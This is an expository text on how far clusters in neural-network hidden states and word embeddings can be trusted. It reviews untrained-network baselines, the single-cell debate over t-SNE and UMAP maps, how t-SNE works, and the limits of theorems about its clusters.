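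|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C |x − y|, with C less than 1

A function with this property is a *contraction*. Now suppose that two different texts end with the same r words. The network applies the same r functions to both hidden states, and each one reduces the difference by at least the factor C. With N hidden units whose values lie between 0 and 1, two states can never be more than √N apart to begin with. After r shared words, therefore,

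distance ≤ Cʳ √N

With 16 hidden units and C = 0.5, for example, two states can be up to 4 apart if their texts end in different words. The limit falls to 2 if the last word is the same, 0.5 if the last three are, and 0.125 if the last five are. Texts with the same last few words must therefore produce states that are close together, however different the earlier words were.

This explains why all the occurrences of one word can form a single branch before training, but not why the branches for *cat* and *dog* should lie near each other. The limit depends on how many of the latest words are the same, and here the very latest word differs. An untrained network can therefore produce Elman's kind of tree only when words like *cat* and *dog* occur after similar words in the text.

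Tiňo and colleagues also tested how well the untrained network's clusters predict symbols. They ran a training sequence through a network with 16 hidden units and divided the hidden states into up to 300 clusters. They then counted which symbols followed each cluster and used the counts to predict new symbols. The counting is a simple kind of learning, but the network itself was not trained. Their score measures the average surprise per symbol, where 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means guessing evenly among the four symbols.

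On one sequence, which recorded changes in a laser's activity, clusters from untrained networks scored 0.17 on average, and those from trained networks scored 0.14. The untrained networks thus achieved nearly all of the trained networks' success.

The other sequence came from an artificial language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first. Every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, as in 1243. The network may have to remember a symbol for a long time before its match arrives, so the last few symbols are often not enough. The untrained clusters scored 0.68 and the trained networks 0.52, and the best possible score was 0.477. Training mattered much more here, as one would expect for a task that requires a long memory.

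Tiňo and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a trained network with predictions extracted from the same network before training. They also recommend a comparison with a model that predicts from the last few symbols and varies how many it uses. Comparing predictions is a stricter test than comparing two pictures because it measures how much training adds. Tiňo and colleagues credit the name "architectural bias" to Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who noticed useful structure in untrained networks in 1999 and also suggested comparing a network's states before and after training.

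### What training changes in recurrent networks

Training could still change the clusters, despite Kolen's result. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTMs) on 59 artificial languages. Each language was defined by a machine with a small number of states, so the researchers knew exactly what a network had to remember at every point in a string.

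In such languages the most recent symbols may not be enough to determine the machine's state. Suppose a string is correct if it contains an even number of *a*s. The machine then has one state for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", and a string ending in *ab* can leave it in either. A cluster based only on the last two letters would mix the two states.

Muškardin and colleagues measured this mixing with an ambiguity score, which is 0 when every cluster contains hidden states from only one machine state and 1 when all the machine states are evenly mixed. In the examples they followed through training, ambiguity fell as the networks became more accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was −0.87 for a simple recurrent network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. Training evidently reorganised the hidden states to suit the task.

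However, the final clusters were often finer than the machine's states. When the researchers set k-means to find eight times as many clusters as the machine had states, it produced perfectly unambiguous clusters for 58% of the 1,350 networks with an accuracy of at least 80%. One of the other clustering methods did better, but sometimes by finding about 1,500 clusters among 2,500 hidden states, which makes a low ambiguity score almost trivial to achieve.

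Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand to solve some of the tasks, added noise to the weights and trained them. Of the 95 that reached perfect accuracy, 90 gave unambiguous clusters with the same k-means setting. These networks were more accurate than many in the larger group, so the starting weights may not explain the whole difference, but the result still suggests that a trained network's clusters depend on its starting weights as well as its training.

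### Why word embeddings are different

The arguments from averaging and wiring do not apply to word embeddings, which start as random numbers and are not computed from the preceding words. In the 512 dimensions that Wang and colleagues used, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 and typically deviates from it by only about 0.04. Two nouns are no more likely to start close together than a noun and a verb.

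Untrained word embeddings are random vectors, so we know in advance that they will show no word classes beyond chance. Running them as a baseline can still be useful, to see what a plotting method produces from random vectors.

In Elman's network, the weights on the 150 connections from each word's input unit to the hidden units were similar to an embedding, since they stayed the same in every context. Elman clustered the hidden states instead, so Plate's warning is a problem for his tree but not for the map of 48 words by Wang and colleagues. Their averaged hidden states gave similar results to the embeddings, but this doesn't show that both got their clusters from the same source. The hidden states would still need an untrained baseline.

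The argument from text statistics does apply to embeddings, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give it a precise form. Imagine a table with a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every context in the training text. The entry for word w and context c is

1 − n(c)/V if w ever follows c, and −n(c)/V if it never does

where n(c) is the number of different words that follow c and V is the size of the vocabulary. If 4 words out of 10 can follow a context, they get 0.6 in that column and the other six get −0.4.

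The network never builds this table, but its embeddings come to reflect the table's main patterns. If *cat* and *dog* follow exactly the same contexts, their rows are identical and their embeddings end up pointing in the same direction. The analysis assumes a very flexible network, very long training and at least as many dimensions as words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave the case of fewer dimensions for future work. Wang and colleagues' LSTM had far fewer dimensions than words, so the result is only a guide to what happened there.

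In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's work, the statistics of the text explain what the network learned, not how clusters could arise without learning. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on sentences about the properties of animals and plants. By the 20th pass through the text, its predictions distinguished animals from plants. Finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, appeared between the 40th and the 200th pass.

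## The case for using the plots only to raise questions

Some researchers hold that a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm one, whatever produced the clusters. A t-SNE map with nouns on one side and verbs on the other is a good reason to test whether the vectors separate the two classes, but the test has to use the vectors rather than the map.

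The distinction comes from the statistician John Tukey, who in the 1970s described *exploratory data analysis* as a complement to confirmatory methods such as hypothesis tests. In exploratory analysis, researchers look through data for patterns they did not expect. De Bodt and colleagues classify two-dimensional maps as exploratory. Biologists who study single cells have argued hardest about whether the maps are good enough even for exploration.

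### Maps of cells

Researchers in single-cell genomics measure how active thousands of genes are in each of many cells, so each cell, like a word in a language model, is represented by a long list of numbers. They usually shorten the lists to a few dozen numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), then draw a map with t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP, introduced in 2018, is also designed to keep neighbours together, but it pulls them towards each other more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter. A 2019 tutorial, *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, recommended UMAP for exploratory plots but warned that t-SNE may exaggerate the differences between groups of cells.

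Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much these maps distort the data. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest cells in the original data and the 30 nearest on the map, and compared the two lists:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (cells on both lists) / (cells on at least one list)

The result is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The averages were consistently above 0.7, and at 0.7 the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. Larger datasets generally did worse. PCA caused part of the loss, but the maps also matched the neighbours in the intermediate PCA data poorly, with averages above 0.8.

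Chari and Pachter then ranked the cell types by their distance from one another. The rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or lower with those in the original data, so the maps were a poor guide to which types are most alike.

Chari and Pachter's third test used groups of cells that are all equally far apart. Such groups can be large in a space with many dimensions, but on a flat surface they can have at most three points. The closest arrangement for four points is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides, and the distortion increases with more points. In the groups they examined, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times higher on the maps than in the original data. In one dataset of mouse embryos, cells that were all close together and cells that were all far apart scattered across the map in the same way.

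### The elephant

Chari and Pachter built a neural network called Picasso to show how little the shape of a map means. It arranges cells into any outline the user chooses while trying to preserve the distances between them. They used it to draw three datasets in the shape of an elephant, then measured how well the elephants and the t-SNE and UMAP maps correlated with the original data on the distances between cell types and the spread of cells within each type. The elephants did about as well as the other maps, or better.

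Chari and Pachter conclude that the maps are counterproductive even for exploration. A researcher who doesn't know which features of a map are real has to explore the method and the data at the same time, and may adjust the settings until the expected pattern appears. They would rather treat such maps as cartoons and draw them after the analysis. To show how clusters relate, they suggest diagrams designed to preserve the chosen distances, including dendrograms.

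### The reply

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) repeated the elephant comparison and got the same scores. They objected to the measures because both correlations concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. A two-dimensional PCA plot scored best on these measures, even though different cell types overlapped heavily in it.

They added four measures. *Recall* is the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data that are also among its ten nearest on the map. *Accuracy* is how often a cell's neighbours on the map belong to its own type. The other two are the silhouette score and a measure of how well clusters found on the map match the cell types.

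In all three datasets, t-SNE and UMAP had an accuracy above 90% and a recall above 15%, while the elephant and the PCA plot had an accuracy below 62% and a recall below 5%. The silhouette scores of t-SNE and UMAP were also more than 0.3 higher.

This comparison may have been biased towards methods that display clusters, because the cell types came from clustering the same gene data. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset in which they knew the true types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

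### Why the verdicts differ

The two sides found similar results for exact neighbours. Lause and colleagues report a recall below 40% for every method. If both lists of neighbours have the same length, a recall of r corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 1 − r/(2 − r), so their result is equivalent to a distance above 0.75. Most of a cell's neighbours on the map are therefore not its true nearest neighbours.

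Lause and colleagues can accept this because the substitutes tend to come from close by and nearly always belong to the same type. That is good enough for a biologist who wants to see whether two types occupy different areas, but not for someone who wants to know which of two types is more like a third. The measures that Chari and Pachter used are relevant to that second question.

The numbers conflict on one point. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predict its type less well on the map than in data with more dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found that the maps did at least as well as the original gene data. The two groups used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), so neither result refutes the other.

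The silhouette scores were also much higher on the maps than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances between cells carry little information in so many dimensions, and that preserving them may even be undesirable. But it also means that the maps make groups look more separate than they are by the original distances, which can mislead anyone who wants to know how separate two groups are.

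Both sides agree that the maps distort distances, that researchers should not run further calculations on them, and that any finding should be checked in the original data. They disagree about whether the maps are worth drawing during exploration. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) takes a middle position, calling UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but wanting the plots kept out of publications. In March 2026, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still described the methods as controversial.

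### What specialists advise

The review by de Bodt and colleagues takes a position close to that of Lause and colleagues, unsurprisingly, since Dmitry Kobak helped lead both papers. Leland McInnes, who introduced UMAP with colleagues, also co-wrote the review.

Researchers who use the plots only to raise questions should still test every hypothesis by other means, and do any clustering on data with more dimensions than the map has. They should also try several methods and settings and report which ones they tried. If a paper's argument relies heavily on a map, the paper should state how well the map preserves the data, for instance by giving the share of nearest neighbours it keeps.

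De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps by citing what researchers have found by looking at them, such as mislabelled samples and clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They also think a published map makes research more transparent, because few readers will download and examine the data themselves. They note that clustering attracts less criticism than mapping, although it also involves subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more by forcing every item into a group. The same objections apply to a dendrogram once someone cuts it into categories.

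The review's one language example is a collection of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The t-SNE and UMAP maps had clusters for recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve all distances, gave blurred pictures without useful structure. The PCA plot captured only 6.6% of the variation in the data.

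### How researchers use the maps

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) examined 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that develops interactive graphics for studying data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues count it as misuse to examine a property that the method is not designed to preserve. By this standard, t-SNE was the most widely misused method, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse.

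Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for judging distances, the density of clusters or *class separability*, meaning how distinct a set of colour-coded classes is. Readers usually judge class separability when they look at a map of nouns and verbs. Jeon and colleagues say such a map can show well how much the classes mix, but tends to exaggerate the distance between them.

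The counts measure the risk of error more than error itself, since Jeon and colleagues assessed whether a method suited its task, not whether the paper's conclusion was false. Their interviews are more worrying. Of 12 researchers who regularly use such maps, eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a picture that was easy to interpret or nice to look at, with well-separated groups. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to anything else.

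*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that, in 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, researchers commonly check that a map shows the groups they already know about, then rely on it to suggest new ones. But a method can show the known groups correctly and still distort the rest.

### What carries over to word vectors

A two-dimensional map has the same limits for words as for cells. The map by Wang and colleagues may have an animate region. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it depends on the distances between groups, the feature of such maps that both sides of the biology dispute trust least. Confirming it would require measuring the distances between the original vectors.

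The numbers from biology do not apply directly to a map of 48 words, which may well keep more of the true neighbours than a map of 20,000 cells, since smaller datasets generally did better. The word map is also much less necessary. Nobody can read through the distances between 20,000 cells, but 48 words have only 1,128 distances, which a researcher can calculate and summarise in seconds. The whole-vocabulary maps by Qin and colleagues are closer to the biologists' situation.

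Picking the words by hand makes a map less useful for exploration, because a set of clear cases leaves little room for surprises. The group *milk*, *farm* and *cow* was a surprise, and Wang and colleagues traced it to its source in the text, as Tukey would have wanted.

Plots that include ambiguous words may not show that the words are ambiguous. In de Bodt and colleagues' maps of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a word such as *play*, which is both a noun and a verb, could appear among the nouns or among the verbs.

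In one respect, word maps are better evidence than cell maps. Biologists often get their cell types by clustering the same data they then plot, so the map is not an independent check on the types. Chari and Pachter point out that common software even uses one table of nearest neighbours for both steps. The labels "noun" and "verb", by contrast, come from grammar, and t-SNE does not use them to place the words.

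Suppose a map of 24 nouns and 24 verbs falls into two groups of 24 that match the labels exactly. There are about 32 trillion ways to choose which 24 of the 48 words are the nouns, and only two of them fit the map. If the vectors had nothing to do with part of speech, the chance of such a match would be about 1 in 16 trillion. It would still be tiny if someone tried a hundred settings and printed the best map. Such a map would be strong evidence that the vectors contain information about part of speech, so a rule against ever using a map to confirm anything seems too strict.

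But the match is weak evidence of how large the difference between nouns and verbs is, and the choice of settings greatly affects how large it looks. Switching to PCA or MDS, which Jeon and colleagues consider more suitable for judging separation, may not help either if word vectors behave like the Wikipedia paragraphs. Since the researcher had the two classes in mind before drawing the map, the hypothesis can be tested on the vectors without first finding the classes by eye.

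## How t-SNE draws its map

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it as an improvement on SNE, a method that Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. The algorithm converts the distances between vectors into probabilities that two words are neighbours. It then moves points around on a plane until the distances on the plane give roughly the same probabilities. After the first step it makes no further use of the original distances, so the map cannot show anything about the vectors that the probabilities leave out.

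### Neighbour probabilities

The algorithm centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on each word i. Every other word j gets a weight that falls with its distance from i, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two vectors, σᵢ is the width of the bell curve around word i, and the sum runs over all words k except i. Van der Maaten and Hinton used Euclidean distance.

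Suppose a word has only three others around it, at squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and the width σ is set so that 2σ² = 1. The weights are exp(−1) = 0.368 for each of the two near words and exp(−4) = 0.018 for the far word. They add up to 0.754, so the probabilities are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The far word is twice as far away as the others, but its probability is about 20 times smaller.

### How perplexity sets the width

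Users don't choose the widths. They choose one perplexity for the whole map, and the algorithm searches for the width around each word that produces it:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. If eight neighbours are equally likely and all others have probability 0, H is 3 and the perplexity is 8. Perplexity is therefore an effective number of neighbours. In the example, H is 1.14 and the perplexity is about 2.2, because the word has two close neighbours and a third with a very small probability.

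If the user sets the perplexity to 2.9 instead, the algorithm widens the bell curve until the probabilities are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. The far word now counts more than half as much as each near one, although the vectors haven't changed. Bergam and colleagues note that perplexity can range from 1 to n − 1 for n words. At n − 1, all the other words count equally, whatever their distance.

### Making the probabilities mutual

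The probability p(j|i) usually differs from p(i|j). An isolated word may have *kitty* as its nearest neighbour while *kitty* has many closer ones. The algorithm combines the two:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

If the example word's probability for a neighbour is 0.488 and the neighbour's probability for that word is 0.2, then with four words in total pᵢⱼ is (0.488 + 0.2)/(2 × 4) = 0.086. Dividing by 2n, where n is the number of words, makes the values for all pairs add up to 1.

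Because each word's own probabilities add up to 1, even a word unlike all the others has ties that total at least 1/(2n). Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because an outlier with almost no ties could end up anywhere on the map with little effect on the fit. But the ties also pull an outlier towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map cannot place one point far from all the others.

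### Similarities on the map

On the plane, where word i has the position yᵢ, the algorithm calculates similarities with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

t-SNE measures similarity between points in the map with a Student t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". This distribution falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. SNE used a Gaussian in the map as well as in the original space, and its maps had what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by only 4. A word can therefore have more neighbors at a moderate distance in the original space than the plane can fit at that distance. In SNE, the many weak attractions from these neighbors pulled the points together in the middle of the map and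 closed the gaps between clusters.

The slower curve solves this by letting moderately distant words move much further out. In the example, the near words had 20 times the probability of the far one. If the map places a near word at distance 1, keeping that ratio requires 1 + d² to be about 40, which puts the far word at a distance of about 6.3. The far word is therefore about six times as far away as the near word on the map, although it was only twice as far away in the original space. This stretching is intended, though in practice the algorithm has to compromise between all the pairs.

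### Why splitting neighbours costs more than joining strangers

The algorithm measures how badly the map fits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

C is 0 when every q equals the corresponding p, and larger when they match poorly. Some errors raise C more than others. For the three probabilities in the example, if a map moves one of the two close neighbours as far away as the third word, the q's are 0.951, 0.024 and 0.024, and C is 1.14 (using natural logarithms). If the map instead brings the far word as close as the other two, all three q's are 0.333 and C is only 0.31.

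The difference comes from the p in front of the logarithm. A pair with a large p and a small q adds a large term, while a pair with a tiny p adds almost nothing whatever its q. Placing two points side by side when they are far apart in the original data still raises the total slightly, because the q's must add up to 1 and a larger q for that pair leaves less for true neighbours.

As a result, two words that are side by side on a map may not be close in the embedding, and the algorithm may have put them together only because it had no better position for them. A wide separation is somewhat better evidence that two words are not close neighbours, but it doesn't guarantee this, since most of each cell's nearest neighbours did not stay near it in the biologists' maps.

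### Moving the points

The original algorithm starts with all the points at random positions close to the centre, then improves the map by *gradient descent*, which means moving every point a little in the direction that lowers the cost. The slope of the cost for word i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹

Each term acts like a spring between two words. If pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the words are too far apart on the map and the spring pulls them together. If pᵢⱼ is smaller, the spring pushes them apart.

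For the first 50 of their 1,000 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the p's by 4, a trick they call *early exaggeration*. Nearly all the q's are then too small to match the p's, so the largest p's have the most effect, and natural clusters contract into tight clumps with empty space between them. The clumps can move past one another into a good overall arrangement before the normal steps begin.

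On a t-SNE map of 6,000 images of handwritten digits, the ten digits formed almost perfectly separate groups, although the algorithm had not used the labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton also made a version that used all 60,000 images to calculate the probabilities. When they guessed each image's digit from its nearest neighbour, they were wrong 5.13% of the time on that map and 5.75% with the original pixels.

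### Why sizes, densities and gaps are unreliable

Multiplying all the distances in the three-neighbour example by ten makes the squared distances 100, 100 and 400. The search then finds a bell curve ten times as wide, and the probabilities stay at 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. In the same way, if the verbs' vectors form the same pattern as the nouns' but are packed ten times as tightly, and the two groups are too far apart to be neighbours, the probabilities within the two groups are identical. Nothing in the cost function then favours drawing one group larger or more densely than the other, so a reader can't conclude from a compact group of verbs on the map that verbs have more similar vectors than nouns.

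Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed this with artificial data in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an interactive article in Distill. They made two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. The points were already two-dimensional, so flattening did not cause the distortion.

The width of a gap is unreliable for a different reason. With the weights in the example, a word at distance 5 gets a weight of about 10⁻¹¹ and a word at distance 10 about 10⁻⁴⁴. Both probabilities are practically 0, so the algorithm pushes both words away regardless of which was further off. The gap also depends on early exaggeration. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, larger values leave more space between clusters, though the choice of value is not very critical.

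The distance between groups on the map can be somewhat informative if the bell curves are wide enough to reach from one group to another. Wattenberg and colleagues made three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the groups looked equally far apart, but at a perplexity of 50 the map gave a good sense of the true distances. When they increased the groups to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well.

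The perplexity formula may explain this. A point in a group of 50 has only 49 others in its group, so at a perplexity of 50 its bell curve must include points from other groups, mostly from the nearer one. In a group of 200, the bell curve can cover 50 or even 100 neighbours within the same group. Readers therefore can't judge a gap between groups without knowing the perplexity and the group sizes, and word classes on one map often differ in size.

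### What changes with perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that SNE is fairly robust to changes in perplexity and that typical values lie between 5 and 50. The same range appears in scikit-learn's documentation, along with a warning that different values can produce significantly different results and that larger datasets usually need larger perplexities. The company Two Six Technologies compared the accuracy of maps under many combinations of settings and found that the best perplexity for a dataset was most likely to be between 2 and 16.

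Low perplexity values can produce clusters on the map that don't exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. At 30, the points were spread evenly, which represents the cloud fairly. A map of untrained word embeddings could also break up into clumps. These clumps would mix nouns with verbs, however, so colouring the words by category gives some protection against mistaking them for learned categories.

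Some structure is visible only at certain perplexities, so a single map may not be enough. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) offers a more systematic check, with scores that flag unreliable points on a map and help users choose settings.

### Starting positions and random seeds

The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small movement can improve. The final positions of the points therefore depend on their starting positions. If those are random, they depend on the *seed*, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Van der Maaten and Hinton called this a major weakness, but found that the quality of the maps varied little from run to run.

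Two maps of similar quality can look different. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop, with a perplexity of 2. Two runs produced a circle, and the other three each broke the loop in a different way. At a perplexity of 50, all five maps were identical apart from rotations and reflections. For most of their other examples, repeated runs gave the same overall shape.

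The points' starting positions mainly affect how the groups lie relative to one another. Becht and colleagues had reported that UMAP preserves this large-scale structure better than t-SNE, but the t-SNE programs they used started from random positions by default, whereas UMAP started from a rough map of the data. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, attributed UMAP's advantage to its starting positions rather than its algorithm. They found that UMAP did as poorly as t-SNE when both started from random positions, and that t-SNE did as well as UMAP when both started from a rough map.

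The usual informative starting layout for t-SNE is a PCA plot. Kobak and Linderman stress that starting this way does not make t-SNE a new algorithm, because it still minimizes the same loss function. In an example from *Preserving global structure*, a guide to the Python library openTSNE, standard t-SNE put points of one colour at both the top and the bottom of the map. Starting from PCA brought them closer together.

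Initializing t-SNE with PCA also makes the map depend much less on the random seed, but it can add only the structure that a PCA plot shows, which was very little for the Wikipedia paragraphs.

Only some t-SNE software now starts from PCA by default. The current version of scikit-learn's *TSNE* does, with a perplexity of 30 and an early exaggeration of 12. An older version, documented in scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.TSNE*, had the same two values but a random start. NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors, still starts at random. None of the three fixes the random seed unless the user does. The same code and word vectors can therefore produce a different arrangement of groups after the user changes or updates the library.

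### The settings behind the child-speech maps

Wang and colleagues state which distance they gave to t-SNE, but they don't report its perplexity, starting positions or seed in their article or in the parts of the appendix that describe the choice of words and show further maps. The perplexities they do report, such as 24.80 for the LSTM, measure how well the networks predict words. The missing settings may be in their published code. Qin and colleagues also describe the distance behind their maps but not these settings.

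By contrast, *Towards Using Diachronic Distributed Word Representations as Models of Lexical Development* (2021) reports a perplexity of 19 for its maps of vectors trained on child-speech data up to the ages of 18 and 36 months. On the 36-month map, words for clothing, body parts and furniture appear in the same region. The paper takes this as a hint that the vectors reflect where people keep clothes and how they wear them. That interpretation relies on where whole groups are placed, which depends heavily on perplexity and the starting positions of the points. Differences between the two maps could also partly reflect different starting positions.

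If Wang and colleagues used the common default perplexity of 30, each word on their 48-word maps had an effective neighbourhood of 30 of the 47 other words. On the first map, each noun has only 23 other nouns as possible neighbours. To reach a perplexity of 30, t-SNE must assign at least 7% of the noun's neighbour probability to verbs, however well the vectors separate the two classes. On the map of eight semantic categories, each word shares its category with only five others, so at the same perplexity t-SNE must assign at least 52% of its neighbour probability to words from other categories.

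Clusters can still form under these conditions. If an animal word divides the remaining 48% equally among the other five animals, each gets almost 10%, while words from other categories get little more than 1% each on average. Tight groups of six would then be fairly good evidence of similar vectors, because this perplexity makes such small groups less likely to form. At a perplexity of 3, the same groups would be less convincing, since small clumps appear at low values even in random data. For the whole-vocabulary maps by Qin and colleagues, a perplexity of 30 would cover only a small percentage of the words, so it would emphasise structure at a much more local scale.

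## What separate groups on a t-SNE map prove

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, t-SNE shows clusters that exist in the data. Someone interpreting a map of nouns and verbs needs the converse, that clusters on the map exist in the word vectors, which these proofs don't establish. Bergam and colleagues also showed that no one can tell from a map how strong the clusters are.

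### When real clusters appear on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied early exaggeration, the opening stage in which the algorithm multiplies all the neighbour probabilities pᵢⱼ by a factor α. They call a group of m points a cluster if every pair in it has a pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the number of points in the whole dataset. They proved that, with a suitable α and step size h, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the map until its width is at most

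c h (α Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

The sum runs over all points j in other clusters, and c is a constant. If nearly all of a word's neighbours belong to its own cluster, the sum is close to 0 and the cluster shrinks to a tiny clump. The definition also includes groups that aren't really clusters, but their sum is large, so the limit on their width is too loose to be informative.

Two clumps could still land on the same spot, though Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that, under stricter conditions, the clumps stay apart with a probability of at least 99%. Distances within a cluster must be nearly equal, distances between clusters must be somewhat larger, and no cluster may be smaller than a tenth of the average size. In their proof, the random starting positions put the clusters'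 centres slightly apart, and each step moves the centres so little that the gaps remain while the clusters shrink. In the end, every point is at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point inside it.

Neither proof covers a map of 48 words made with common settings. Arora and colleagues require the number of clusters to be much smaller than the fifth root of n, which is about 2.2 for 48 words. Linderman and Steinerberger require α times h to be no larger than roughly n, but the standard values they cite, 12 and 200, multiply to 2,400. t-SNE may still show real clusters in such a small dataset, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

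Both proofs also cover t-SNE only up to the end of early exaggeration. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, point out that the guarantees apply to a finished map only if the remaining steps don't change the map much. In their experiments, the finished maps differed significantly from those at the end of early exaggeration.

### Why the reverse does not follow

For data already known to be clustered, Linderman and Steinerberger say that if t-SNE produces k clusters with suitable settings, then the data contain exactly k clusters. A reader of a word map can't use this claim to find out whether the word embeddings are clustered at all.

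The theorem by Arora and colleagues also covers clusters that are barely separate by ordinary distance. One of their examples is a set of round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, each with a radius of about √d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart. In 512 dimensions, the radius would be 22.6 and the centres would be 4.8 apart. Two points from the same cloud would typically be 32.0 apart, and two points from different clouds 32.4. The silhouette score would be about 0.01.

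In such a case, t-SNE would correctly show two clusters. But someone who sees two tight clumps with empty space between them would be unlikely to guess that distances within and between the clusters differ by about 1%.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam and colleagues traced the problem to a simple property of the algorithm, which John Lee and Michel Verleysen had also studied. Adding the same constant C to all the squared distances doesn't change the map. The weight of a neighbour at distance d becomes

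exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−C / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same for all of a word's neighbours, so it cancels when the algorithm divides each weight by their sum.

In the example of a word with three neighbours, the squared distances were 1, 1 and 4, and the probabilities were 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101, 101 and 104. With the same bell curve, the probabilities don't change, so the perplexity doesn't either, and the search for a width selects the same one. But the far word is now only 1.015 times as far away as the near ones, when before it was twice as far.

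The algorithm can turn such a small difference into a twentyfold difference in probability because perplexity fixes the width of the curve. The user has asked for about 2.2 effective neighbours, so the algorithm has to narrow the curve until one of the three words gets very little probability. If the width grew in proportion to the distances, so that 2σ² was 101 instead of 1, the probabilities would be 0.337, 0.337 and 0.327.

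### Impostor datasets

By combining this property with the fact that multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the map either, Bergam and colleagues could turn any dataset into what they call an impostor. They replace each distance d with a new distance d′:

d′² = (1 − C)² d² + C

where C lies between 0 and 1. As C approaches 1, all the distances approach 1 and the clusters fade away, but the possible t-SNE maps stay the same at every perplexity.

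Suppose the distance between any two nouns is 1, the distance between any two verbs is 1, and the distance between any noun and any verb is 2. The silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If we add 100 to all the squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to 0.015. Bergam and colleagues proved that adding a large enough constant can make the score as small as one likes. They also proved that a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. Similar results hold for two other common measures of clustering, the Calinski–Harabasz index and the Dunn index.

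They also built an impostor dataset from real data on the gene activity of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original, although a table of the distances showed much weaker clusters.

An impostor is a set of vectors that produces the same t-SNE map as the original even though its distances are all nearly equal. It keeps the order of the original distances, so each word has the same nearest neighbour. A map that separates nouns from verbs perfectly is therefore still strong evidence that the vectors contain information about part of speech, since even in an impostor, nouns are slightly closer to other nouns than to verbs. The map can't show whether they are closer by half or by 1%.

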